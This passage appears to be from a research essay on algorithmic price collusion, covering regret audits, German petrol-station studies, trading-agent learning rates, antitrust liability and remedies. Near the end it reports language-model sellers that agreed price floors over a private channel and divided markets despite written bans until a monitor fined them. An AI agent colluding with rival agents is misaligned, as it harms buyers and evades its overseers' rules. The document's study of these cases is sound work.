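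Prices that move together are not reliable evidence of coordination either. Competitors' prices all move when a shared cost rises or when they can all see a change in demand. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* gives the example of hotels in a business district, where demand is higher during the week. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents cut their prices and raised them again without remembering any past move, so an apparent price war may not be one. US courts infer a conspiracy from parallel pricing only when further evidence tends to rule out independent decisions.

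Competent learning can create correlation. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, study a learner with no swap regret whose opponent adjusts gradually. They prove that in some games the learner's choices must eventually carry useful information about the opponent's. They constructed these games for the proof, and real markets may not resemble them. But the result means correlated prices do not show that sellers communicated, or even that they learned badly.

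### Estimating regret from a seller's records

Regret is more informative than price because it compares what a seller earned with what it could have earned. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* proposes an audit based on regret, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, extend the audit to more kinds of program. Both papers treat a seller as non-collusive if it comes close to the best response to its market, whatever its rivals do. They measure how close it comes using swap regret, which they call calibrated regret.

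For every round, the seller supplies the price it posted, the quantity it sold, and the probability its program gave to each price. The auditor needs neither source code nor rivals' prices. If the program changes slowly, the auditor can replace the probabilities with the frequency of each price over a period. The audit then has four steps:

1. **Estimate demand.** The auditor divides the sales at the posted price by the probability of that price, and enters zero for the other prices the program might have chosen. A price with a 5% probability therefore counts twenty times over when it comes up, which makes the average correct over many rounds. For a price the program never uses, the auditor assumes the same sales as at the next lower price in use. If there is no lower price in use, the auditor assumes the maximum, one unit.
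2. **Estimate regret.** For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned most in those same rounds, and adds up the gains.
3. **Allow for unknown costs.** The auditor repeats the calculation for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest regret.
4. **Compare with a threshold.** The seller passes if this regret plus an error margin is at most 2r, where r is the regret the regulator is willing to accept.

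For an assumed cost c, the estimate over T rounds is

R(c) = Σₚ max_q (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p) [(q − c)x̂ₜ(q) − (p − c)x̂ₜ(p)]

where πₜ(p) is the probability of price p in round t and x̂ₜ is the estimated demand. A seller that passes is "plausibly" non-collusive, because at least one reasonable cost would explain its prices.

Swap regret matters when a seller knows something about its buyers. In an example from *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, one seller can recognise customers who value the goods little. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so its ordinary regret is not positive. But its swap regret is positive, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 every time it charged 0.66.

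### A stuck seller under audit

Suppose a seller's program is stuck at a price of 8 in Asker and colleagues' market, where the unit cost is 2. Its rival also always charges 8. For simplicity, assume only three prices are possible. A program that never tries other prices produces too little data, so *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* suggests mixing in random prices. In this example, the seller draws its price at random in 15% of rounds, and its program ignores the results of those rounds.

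| Price | Share of rounds | Units sold | Profit | Best replacement | Gain per round overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 0.90 × 2 = 1.80 |
| 7 | 5% | 1 | 5 | none | 0 |
| 6 | 5% | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |

The seller posts a price of 7 in about 50 of 1,000 rounds. Each sale at that price counts as 1/0.05, or 20 units, so estimated demand is 50 × 20/1,000, or one unit, which is correct. Regret is 1.85 a round, compared with an average profit of 3.15.

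If the regulator knows the cost lies between 1 and 3, the lowest regret in that range is 1.40. The seller clearly fails with a cut-off of 0.20, leaving aside the error margin. If the regulator would accept a cost as high as 6, regret falls to 0.05 and the seller passes. At that cost, half a unit sold at 8 earns as much as a whole unit sold at 7.

The rule for unused prices puts the burden of proof on the seller. In the full market, a seller that always charged the competitive price of 2.13 and split the buyers with its rival would fail the audit. The auditor could not rule out from the seller's record that it would have sold just as much at 10, and so would estimate a regret of about 3.9.

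### How much data the audit needs

Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit gives reliable verdicts once the number of rounds reaches

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k·p_max/r)² × (1/π_min + 1)²

where k is the number of prices, p_max the highest of them, π_min the lowest probability of any price in use, and α the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. A seller whose regret is below r then passes, and one whose regret is above 2r at every plausible cost fails. Between those levels the verdict could go either way.

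The test needs a very large amount of data. With five prices, each posted at least 10% of the time, an r of 5% of the highest price and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 17 million rounds, or 32 years at one price a minute. With fifteen prices, a minimum probability of 1% and an r of 1%, it gives about 400 billion rounds. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales, and leave a less demanding test as an open problem.

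The regret estimate was tested on two memoryless Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20. After a million rounds, the sellers usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The low-cost seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and about 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.006, that seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor considered 0.30 reasonable. Because the sellers could not remember a rival's prices or punish the rival for them, the estimate detected a failure to learn.

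This comparison leaves out the error margin. The sellers explored in only 1% of rounds, across 19 prices, so the published formula would give a margin of about 150 after a million rounds at 95% confidence, which is too large for any seller to pass. The simulation therefore shows that regret can reveal a stuck seller, but not that the full audit would work with a realistic amount of data.

### What a failed audit establishes

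A failed audit rules out competitive pricing for any plausible level of costs. It cannot distinguish a punishment scheme from a learning error, because the regret calculation leaves out any retaliation that a lower price might have set off.

Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a program that optimises badly would fail the audit without colluding. They don't consider this serious, because good programs are readily available and a profit-seeking firm has no reason to use a bad one. That is a reasonable defence of the audit as a minimum standard for programs, but it doesn't make a failed audit evidence of an agreement. Firms that share a learning error may also well earn more than competent ones.

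Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, distinguishes collusion from non-competitive conduct by one seller. The note discusses a model by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and the other learns the best response. Prices stay high and both sellers profit, although neither threatens the other. Hartline argues that this is not collusion, because collusion requires choices by at least two sellers and the learner only did what any good pricing program would do. The learner would pass an audit that the other seller would fail.

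Under this definition, an auditor who finds that all sellers but one are responding well can rule out collusion. The remaining seller might be naive or manipulating the market, and Hartline warns that a regulator may struggle to tell which. If two sellers have both failed to learn, neither is responding well, so an audit of both could not rule out collusion or show that it happened.

### German petrol stations

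Field studies usually lack the data for such an audit, so economists compare markets before and after sellers adopt pricing software. Even that is difficult, because information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*).

The best-known study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), on petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. Stations there must report every price change to a public database. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain how they inferred which stations had adopted it. They tracked four measures for each station:

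- the number of price changes a day
- the speed of response to competitors' changes
- the response to crude oil shocks
- the response to local weather

For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most breaks came in the summer of 2017.

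Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters does not base its decisions on any one station's circumstances. This method could still mislead if a brand changed its pricing policy when it introduced the software.

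Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. The published version reports an increase only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40%. The estimates changed between versions. Assad and colleagues' January 2021 version used three measures, counted about 30% of stations as adopters, and found increases of 9% on average and 38% where both stations in a two-station market adopted. Bichler and colleagues cite 28% for two-station markets, and a webinar announcement from MSI (2024) gives 30% for markets with two or three stations.

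These comparisons make some explanations unlikely. If the software only forecast demand or costs better, stations without competitors should have gained too. A general change in fuel costs would also have affected stations that did not adopt the software. But whether the cause is punishment or shared learning errors, margins would rise only when everyone adopts, since a competitor that neither retaliates nor errs would undercut the rest.

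The timing of the margin increases does not settle the matter either. In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, and Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs were learning to collude tacitly. But prices also rose during learning among Asker and colleagues' memoryless sellers, which could not punish anyone. A station that changed its price ten times a day would make fewer than 4,000 changes in a year, far short of the millions of rounds that simulated Q-learners need. The German software may learn differently, though, and developers say their programs start from historical data.

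The strongest evidence for strategic coordination is how stations reacted to each other. After both had adopted, a station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with its own cut, but no more likely to follow a rise. If rivals match cuts quickly enough, undercutting isn't profitable. Response speed was one of the signs used to identify adoption, so faster reactions are partly a matter of definition. But that doesn't explain the difference between cuts and rises, which simulated Q-learners don't show because they react to both.

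This favours a strategic explanation, though competing stations also have reason to match price cuts but not price rises. The public data contain prices but not each station's sales, so they can't show whether a lower price would have earned more. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the brands or software firms.

The stations' software might also share a design. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted a program from one supplier, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov recommend a census, because nobody outside the industry can see which program each station uses. In the June 2026 version of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, simulated prices stayed high only when a few sellers all used the same version of certain algorithms, and fell quickly to the Nash level when sellers used different ones.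 If German margins had risen only where stations shared a program, correlated learning or the supplier's design would become more likely explanations.

### Online sellers and other fuel markets

Pricing software can also make markets more competitive. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online retail, finds that firms cut their prices by about 17% when they began using repricing tools, and that market prices fell by about 10%. Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price to get competitors to follow, and the study finds these effective. The companies designed the resets to escape price competition, so the increases can be explained without a learning error.

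*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites an estimate that algorithms helped set the prices of about a third of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015. Bichler and colleagues describe a UK case in which poster sellers on Amazon used simple pricing algorithms to carry out a cartel. The sellers had an actual agreement, but an outsider could not have inferred it from matching prices alone.

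Margins may also be high because a firm cannot see its rivals' prices. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied another petrol market, where an antitrust settlement cut one firm off from detailed data on its rivals' prices. Competition weakened and margins rose. Their explanation is that a firm without this information is in effect committed to its own prices, which makes its rivals less aggressive. If punishment had been holding margins up, they should have fallen when the firm lost the means to monitor its rivals. An outsider might also mistake such a firm for one that had failed to learn, since neither responds to its rivals.

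Investigators sometimes learn more from documents than from prices. In April 2026, Brazil's competition tribunal approved a settlement with Aprix, a supplier of pricing software for petrol stations. According to Truth on the Market's *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (2026), the company's marketing helped prompt the case. In its webinars, Aprix told clients that "Lowering price almost never pays off" and warned that a station that attacked the market would invite retaliation. The case ended without a finding of collusion. The marketing is good evidence that Aprix wanted its clients to expect retaliation, but it doesn't show whether stations that cut their prices lost money.

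## Who is responsible when no agent meant to coordinate?

A court can look for intent by questioning the people who chose a pricing program's settings, since it cannot question the program. Some settings make a program learn badly, and when rivals' programs learn badly too, all the firms using them can earn more. A firm might therefore choose such settings on purpose.

### Would a trader choose to learn badly?

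In the noisy trading market, programs with a high learning rate drop good aggressive orders after a few bad draws. Dou and colleagues let each of two traders use one of four learning rates there, so that a better learner could face a worse one. Figures from the March 2025 version of their paper give a trader's profit index for each pairing:

| Own learning rate | Rival at 0.001 | Rival at 0.01 | Rival at 0.05 | Rival at 0.1 |
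|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A score above 1 is possible because a trader facing an over-cautious rival can earn more than half of a cartel's profit.

If 0.001 and 0.1 were the only choices, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. A trader that chooses 0.001, and so learns better, earns 1.2 instead of 0.8 if the other chooses 0.1, and 0.2 instead of 0.1 if the other also chooses 0.001. Each trader therefore prefers 0.001 whatever the other does, but they earn only 0.2 each if both choose it, compared with 0.8 each if both choose 0.1.

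With all four rates, the dilemma is less strict. The rate of 0.001 never does worse than any other, but against a rival at 0.001, the rates of 0.01 and 0.05 do just as well to one decimal place. The rounded figures therefore also allow a stable outcome in which one trader learns well and earns 0.8 or 0.9, while the other learns less well and earns 0.2.

The gains and losses are small. Two poor learners each make about 54.3 per period. A trader that upgrades alone makes about 56.7, a gain of 4.5%, and if both upgrade, they make about 50.6 each, a loss of 7%.

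Dou and colleagues argue that traders would nevertheless settle on poor learners, because if one adopted a better algorithm, the others would have to follow, and the race would leave everyone with minimal profits. The prospect of that race acts as a threat against upgrading. Suppose a trader that upgrades earns 1.2 until its rival also upgrades, and 0.2 from then on. Staying at 0.8 is better as long as a dollar earned when the rival reacts is worth at least 40 cents today. For a firm that discounts profits by 5% a year, that holds even if the rival takes ten years to react.

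The weak point in this argument is that the rival might not react. A trader that stays at 0.1 against an upgraded rival makes about 49.9 per period, and upgrading would raise that by only about 1%. A low learning rate also needs longer training, which could cost more than the gain. The race might therefore stop after one upgrade, and a firm that foresaw this would upgrade.

Dou and colleagues also tested programs that learn their own learning rate, and report that these can settle on high rates together, which they call strategic coordination. But this could also happen because the programs fail to learn that a lower rate is more profitable, just as they can fail to learn that a larger order is. Fixing one program's learning rate at 0.001 and watching whether the other lowers its own would help distinguish strategic coordination from a failure to learn.

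In the calm market, where punishment keeps profits up, firms face no such dilemma. Two traders that both use a rate of 0.01 score about 0.7 each, and neither can do better by changing its rate alone. Two at 0.001 score 0.4, and two at 0.1 score 0.3. A firm that tuned its program for profit could therefore choose a rate that supports collusion without knowing it.

### Choosing a bias directly

Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, a paper since retitled *Learned Collusion*, studies players who set a bias themselves. Instead of the action with the highest estimate Q(a), Compte's player picks the action with the highest value of

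Q(a) + b·G(a)

where G(a) describes the action, for example 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and the player chooses b once, before play begins. With b at 0.10, an agent that values defection at 2.00 and cooperation at 1.95 cooperates.

Each player picks the bias b that gives it the highest long-run payoff, given the other's b. A very large bias cannot last, because an unbiased opponent would discover through occasional experiments that it can exploit a player who always cooperates. But a moderate bias can raise a player's long-run payoff. Two unbiased learners alternate between periods with a lot of cooperation and long spells in which both mostly defect. They get out of such a spell only if both try cooperating at about the same time. A bias towards cooperation lowers a player's payoff in the cooperative periods, but it makes the spells of defection rarer and shorter.

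The advantage is greater when chance affects each player's payoffs separately. Unbiased learners then find it harder to resume cooperation at the same time, but Compte finds equilibrium biases that sustain about as much cooperation as when payoffs are certain. In the market simulated by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, memoryless sellers with equilibrium biases mostly charge more than the Nash price, with occasional disorderly phases.

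This is a stronger case for deliberate bias than the learning-rate game in the noisy market, because no player can gain by changing its own b. A firm also doesn't need to understand its rivals. Compte suggests that it could run two versions of its program and keep the one that earns more, as companies already do with automated bidding. The test would have to be long, because a short one would show the earnings lost to the bias but miss most of the gain, which depends on how the rival's estimates change. Compte assumes that players find the best bias and does not model how they find it.

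A firm that behaved this way would have made an independent, profitable choice that outsiders would struggle to detect. Whether it broke the law would depend mainly on whether the law requires an agreement.

### The American requirement of an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Firms that separately decide to charge high prices do not violate it, even if each expects the others to do the same. Independently trained agents that charge high prices because of a shared bias are even further from a violation, since this can happen without anyone expecting the others to charge high prices.

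They could still look guilty. To infer an agreement from parallel prices, courts look for "plus factors", such as conduct against a firm's own interest. A human manager who refuses a price cut that would nearly double profits may have promised rivals not to make it. Asker and colleagues' stuck sellers turn down such a cut in every round because their estimates are wrong. Refusing a profitable price cut is therefore much weaker evidence of a conspiracy when programs set the prices than when human managers do.

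In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (August 2025), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit considered whether competitors that share a supplier can be liable without an agreement among themselves. Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip complained that the hotels had licensed the same pricing software and then charged more. On appeal, the guests no longer claimed that the hotels had conspired with each other, but argued that the licences themselves restrained trade. The court disagreed, because the hotels remained free to reject the software's recommendations and the guests did not claim that it pooled the hotels' confidential data. On this reasoning, using agents that share a supplier and a learning bias would not be an unlawful restraint of trade, and the case against using separately trained agents would be even weaker.

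The case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, differs because the government alleged that landlords shared private data through the software. In a settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use competitors' non-public data to calculate rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least twelve months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limit price decreases. Such features resemble Compte's b because they tilt the program towards a high price regardless of its estimates. The settlement binds only RealPage and sets no general rule. It would not cover landlords who each trained a program on their own records, as in Baek and colleagues' simulation of Boston.

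Firms can sometimes be liable without an agreement. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which only the Commission enforces, bans unfair methods of competition. In 1984 a federal appeals court limited its use in a case against makers of lead additives for petrol, who had separately adopted similar pricing practices. The court held that without an agreement, the Commission must show some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason. A firm that chose a fast learner to save on training would have an independent business reason, but it would be at greater risk of liability if its files showed that it had rejected a better learner to keep rivals from upgrading.

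### California and New York

Two states passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as a method used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to influence a price. It forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, or while coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price. It also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under the state's antitrust act, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude independent action. The plaintiff must still prove a conspiracy or coercion to win.

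Separately trained agents are not a common pricing algorithm, so these provisions do not cover a bias they share. If two sellers bought the same program, the definition might apply, but only if the program used competitor data. It therefore fits Asker and colleagues' synchronous sellers, which need the rival's price, but not their asynchronous sellers, which use no competitor data and compete less. Neither type would be liable without a conspiracy or coercion.

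New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, covers only residential rents. It applies to software with a "coordinating function", meaning software that collects data such as rents or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses them, and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations counts as having agreed not to compete. The law could cover a shared learning bias, since it doesn't matter why the recommended rent is too high. But it does not apply if each landlord's agent learns alone, even if all the agents make the same error, because the landlords' data must pass through a common program.

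Hartline and colleagues criticise both laws, along with proposed federal measures, for trying to suppress implicit communication between algorithms. They proved that in some games competent learners cannot avoid generating useful information about each other, so a rule that requires full independence could exclude the programs most likely to compete. This objection is sound against such a rule but seems overstated against these two statutes, because a program that learns only from its own firm's results meets neither definition. The difference between synchronous and asynchronous sellers is a better reason for concern, since it suggests that restricting competitor data can remove information a program needs to correct its errors.

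### Concerted practices in Europe

Article 101 of the EU treaty covers concerted practices as well as agreements. In the 1972 *Dyestuffs* case, the Court of Justice described concerted practices as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms may still adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, but they may not coordinate through direct or indirect contact, which independently trained agents do not have.

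In the 1993 *Woodpulp* case, the European Court of Justice held that parallel prices alone prove a concerted practice only if no other explanation is plausible. A firm could therefore defend itself by proving that its pricing program made a learning error that could explain the prices.

Firms that use a common platform can be held responsible for coordination if they know what the platform does. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system told travel agencies that it would cap their discounts. The court held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly. Clients of a software supplier might be in a similar position if the supplier told them that its program rarely tested lower prices and they kept using it without objecting. Clients could not have accepted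 or objected to a bias that nobody knew about.

A firm is responsible for what its pricing algorithm does. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat the algorithm like an employee or consultant under the firm's direction or control. But if the algorithm merely failed to find a better price, the firm is responsible only for an error, which Article 101 doesn't prohibit.

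Dou and colleagues cite Harrington's 2018 discussion of another definition, under which collusion means high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, with or without an explicit agreement. This definition would cover the traders in the calm market, whose programs punish, but not those in the noisy market, whose profits are about as high.

### Market manipulation and intent

Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with Dou and Goldstein, describes their result as a risk of market manipulation despite "AI having no intention of collusion". Under US law, the lack of intent would usually defeat a manipulation charge. Section 9 of the Securities Exchange Act prohibits certain trades made to induce others to buy or sell. The broader ban on manipulation and deception in section 10(b) requires scienter, a guilty state of mind, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that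 negligence is not enough. In commodity markets, recklessness can suffice for some offences, but spoofing is defined as placing orders with the intent to cancel them.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies more on effects. Under Article 12, an order can be manipulative if it gives a false signal about supply or demand or secures a price at an artificial level, and the basic definition does not mention intent. The over-cautious traders still seem unlikely to meet that definition. Their orders are real, they buy when the asset is worth more than expected, and they move the price towards the asset's value, though not far enough. No general rule obliges a trader to use everything it knows.

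Authorities can also act against poor control of trading programs. EU rules require firms to test their trading algorithms and to have systems that prevent them from contributing to a disorderly market. Under the UK's regime for senior managers, a regulator can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach by the firm. These rules are close to a negligence standard, but they mainly address disorder and abuse, which steady, shared caution does not produce.

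### Four grounds for holding someone responsible

Brown asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent. Negligence is one familiar answer, since a person can be liable for carelessness without meaning any harm. Other possible grounds for liability are an agreement, a common supplier, and continued use after the harm is known. Each ground requires different evidence from the developer that built the program, the supplier that sells it and the firm that deploys it, although the developer and supplier are often the same company.

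| Ground | Evidence from the developer | Evidence from the supplier | Evidence from the deploying firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Design notes or messages about a joint plan | Marketing or contracts that invited competitors to price together | Messages to rivals, or proof that it joined knowing that they would |
| Common supplier | Whether copies share starting estimates, exploration schedules or parameters | Client lists and records of pooled data | Licence terms, and how often it accepted the recommended price |
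| Negligence | Tests against copies of the program, and known faults left in place | Default settings, warnings and updates | Logs of how often the program tried other prices, and who reviewed them |
| Continued use | Internal reports of programs getting stuck | Results across clients and complaints from buyers | Dated reports of overpricing, and the decision to leave the program running |

Courts are most familiar with evidence of an agreement, but this evidence is the least likely to exist here, because agents that learned badly independently of each other may not have exchanged any messages.

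#### A common supplier

Unlike its clients, a software supplier can see whether its program settles at high prices wherever competitors use it. This makes the supplier a natural candidate for responsibility, but the pricing simulations showed that sharing software is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared bias.

With language models, the common supplier may not sell a pricing product. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, finds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. Competing firms will therefore often build on the same model. In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at the same price, so one model's pricing tendency could affect many markets. But the company that trained the model may not know that two of its customers compete,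 or even that they use it to set prices.

The opinion quotes the European Commission's description of AI agents as operating autonomously, "meaning they are not directly controlled by a human". This is consistent with the Commission's view that a firm controls its pricing algorithm, because a firm that approves no individual price still chooses the program, gives it a goal and can switch it off. The opinion also notes that AI agents in France already recommended products at the time but could not yet complete purchases. Any problem of this kind in French consumer markets would more likely involve sellers' agents than buyers'.

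#### Negligence

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and harm caused by that failure. The duty is the main obstacle. Courts in common-law countries rarely award damages for purely financial loss between parties with no special relationship, and a seller does not normally owe its customers a competitive price. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. Customers who had only overpaid would have no claim under it. A duty to prevent learning failures would therefore probably need new legislation.

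Carelessness would be easier to show. A developer could run the program against a copy of itself and then check whether an untried price would have earned more. Testing the program alone in a market would not be enough, because the sellers in Hansen and colleagues' study would have passed that test. A firm using the program could check its logs to see whether the program had retried lower prices since its rivals last changed theirs.

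Causation can be fairly clear even when several firms were careless. In Asker and colleagues' memoryless market, either of two sellers stuck at high prices could have made prices competitive by switching to a synchronous learner. Each firm's carelessness was therefore necessary for nearly all of the overcharge, and neither could argue that customers would have overpaid anyway.

In the trading market, one careful firm would have made less difference. Judging from the profits at different learning rates, the price moves about 57% of the way to the asset's value with two poor learners, 60% with one poor and one very good learner, and 67% under competition. Replacing one poor learner would have prevented only about a quarter of the harm, and a court would have to divide responsibility for the rest between the firms.

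#### Continued use

A firm that knows its pricing program never tries lower prices is more blameworthy than one that doesn't know, but under present antitrust law this knowledge makes little difference to liability. A human manager may lawfully keep prices high after noticing that rivals do the same, so it would be odd if leaving such a program unchanged were an offence.

The firm's reason for keeping the program matters more. If the firm expects no reaction from rivals, it has an interest in replacing the program to earn more. If it keeps the program because it expects a replacement to lead rivals to cut their prices or upgrade their own software, and it is right, the coordination has become strategic. The coordination now works through the firms' choice of software, while the programs still respond to nothing. An internal memo comparing the two outcomes would be good evidence of this, but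 it would not prove an agreement.

Liability based on knowledge also gives firms a reason not to test their programs, because a firm that never tests has no damaging reports in its files. A duty to monitor would remove that advantage, but it would make small firms test software that they may not understand.

### What the Bank of England expects of people

Bank of England officials have mostly discussed responsibility as a matter of supervision. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in a June 2026 speech that a human must be responsible for the models, according to Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*.

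Breeden also said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Breeden considered it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action. The two positions are consistent only if the responsible person answers for choosing, testing and monitoring the agent. A head of trading could not have approved each order, and in the noisy market no single order would have looked wrong.

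Hall spoke again on November 11, 2026, at a workshop on quantitative finance, in a speech the Bank of England lists as *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall said autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Later that month, the committee assessed what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

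These warnings don't set rules on liability, and they emphasize market stress. But traders that all hold back after chance losses make prices less accurate and markets less liquid every day, and a supervisor watching for sudden swings could miss this harm.

### Liability for the outcome

A legislature could make firms liable, regardless of fault, whenever prices stay well above the competitive level. An authority would then not have to prove whether the agents punish price cuts or have failed to learn. Firms would have a reason to find errors that now make them money.

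The objection to such a price test is that it would punish lawful, independent pricing, even if the authority knew every firm's costs. In Calvano and colleagues' 2020 market, a seller whose rival is stuck at a price of 1.70 does best by charging about 1.575, well above the Nash price of 1.473. That seller would be liable because its rival had learned badly, even if it had learned perfectly itself and had no agreement with anyone.

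A test based on regret, such as the audits that Hartline and colleagues propose, avoids this injustice. It would pass the seller at 1.575 and fail the one at 1.70. But it can penalize the firm that loses from the error. In the trading market, a lone over-cautious trader would fail the test, while the aggressive rival that profits from its mistake would pass.

US courts have also had a practical reason for leaving independent pricing alone. In *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. This problem is serious when agents punish price cuts. It is much less serious when a seller's program has never learned that a lower price would be more profitable, because a court could order the firm to test lower prices without telling it to ignore its rivals.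 The case for liability without an agreement is therefore stronger for learning failures than for tacit collusion between people, even though the firms are less to blame.

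## Which remedies work against which cause?

Most remedies work better against one cause than the other. A court order to test lower prices, for example, works better against a learning error than against punishment. But a program that learns well enough to correct its errors might also learn to punish.

### Bans on communication, and fines

Banning communication would not prevent this kind of coordination, because the agents do not communicate. Dou and colleagues note that enforcers look for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, but the traders they simulated show neither. Even the traders that punish each other in the calm market need only the last price to do so. Goldstein (2026) describes a world of AI traders "where explicit communication is not the culprit". A broader ban could also harm financial markets, because they need some communication to stay efficient and stable,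 and regulators struggle to distinguish it from manipulation.

Closing private channels makes more sense for language models, since Anthropic's sellers used one to agree on price floors. Closing that channel would not have been enough, because they also matched prices through public listings.

The threat of a fine does not deter a program that does not predict the fine. But if the authority deducts the fine from the program's reward, the program learns from it as it does from any other result. Suppose two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 market are stuck at a price of 1.70, where each earns 0.304 a round, and each estimates the value of its best alternative at 0.28. With a learning rate of 0.15, fining each seller 0.05 for every round at 1.70 would make them abandon that price after five rounds. Sellers that hold the price with grim triggers would need a larger fine. With a discount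 factor of 0.95 and no fine for undercutting, staying at 1.70 remains worthwhile for them until the fine exceeds about 0.076 a round, a quarter of their profit.

Because authorities don't catch every offence, *Institutional AI* uses the rule that the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. At 1.70 each seller gains 0.081 a round over the Nash outcome, so with a one-in-ten chance of detection the fine must be at least 0.81. A stuck seller makes no such calculation, but a single fine of 0.81 would still lower its estimate for 1.70 from 0.304 to about 0.18. It would then stop charging 1.70 for the same reason that traders in the noisy market gave up good orders after bad luck, but the next price it tries might not be lower.

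Real antitrust fines are usually imposed years after the prices were set, and the company pays them, so the pricing programs don't learn from them. Fines can still give the owner a reason to retrain or replace the program, provided the law makes the owner liable even without an agreement.

### Written rules and collected fines for language models

A language model can read a prohibition, so researchers can test whether a written ban is enough. *Institutional AI* tested this with two firms that sold two products and chose how much of each to produce. Firms collude in this market when each leaves one product largely to the other firm. The experiment used three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), each paired with itself and with the other two.

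In one version, the firms had no rules. In another, their prompts included a fixed text forbidding collusion and market division. In the third, a program that used no language model monitored the public record of quantities and market shares. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm. Firms could earn back their good standing. Each version ran 90 times, and a score from 0 to 4 measured how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their Nash levels.

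| Version | Average score | Runs with severe collusion | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% | 76,711 |
| Monitoring and fines | 1.82 | 6% | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with it than without it (a score of 3.60 against 2.93). Monitoring and fines lowered the score for all six pairings, but the firms did not simply comply. The monitor acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

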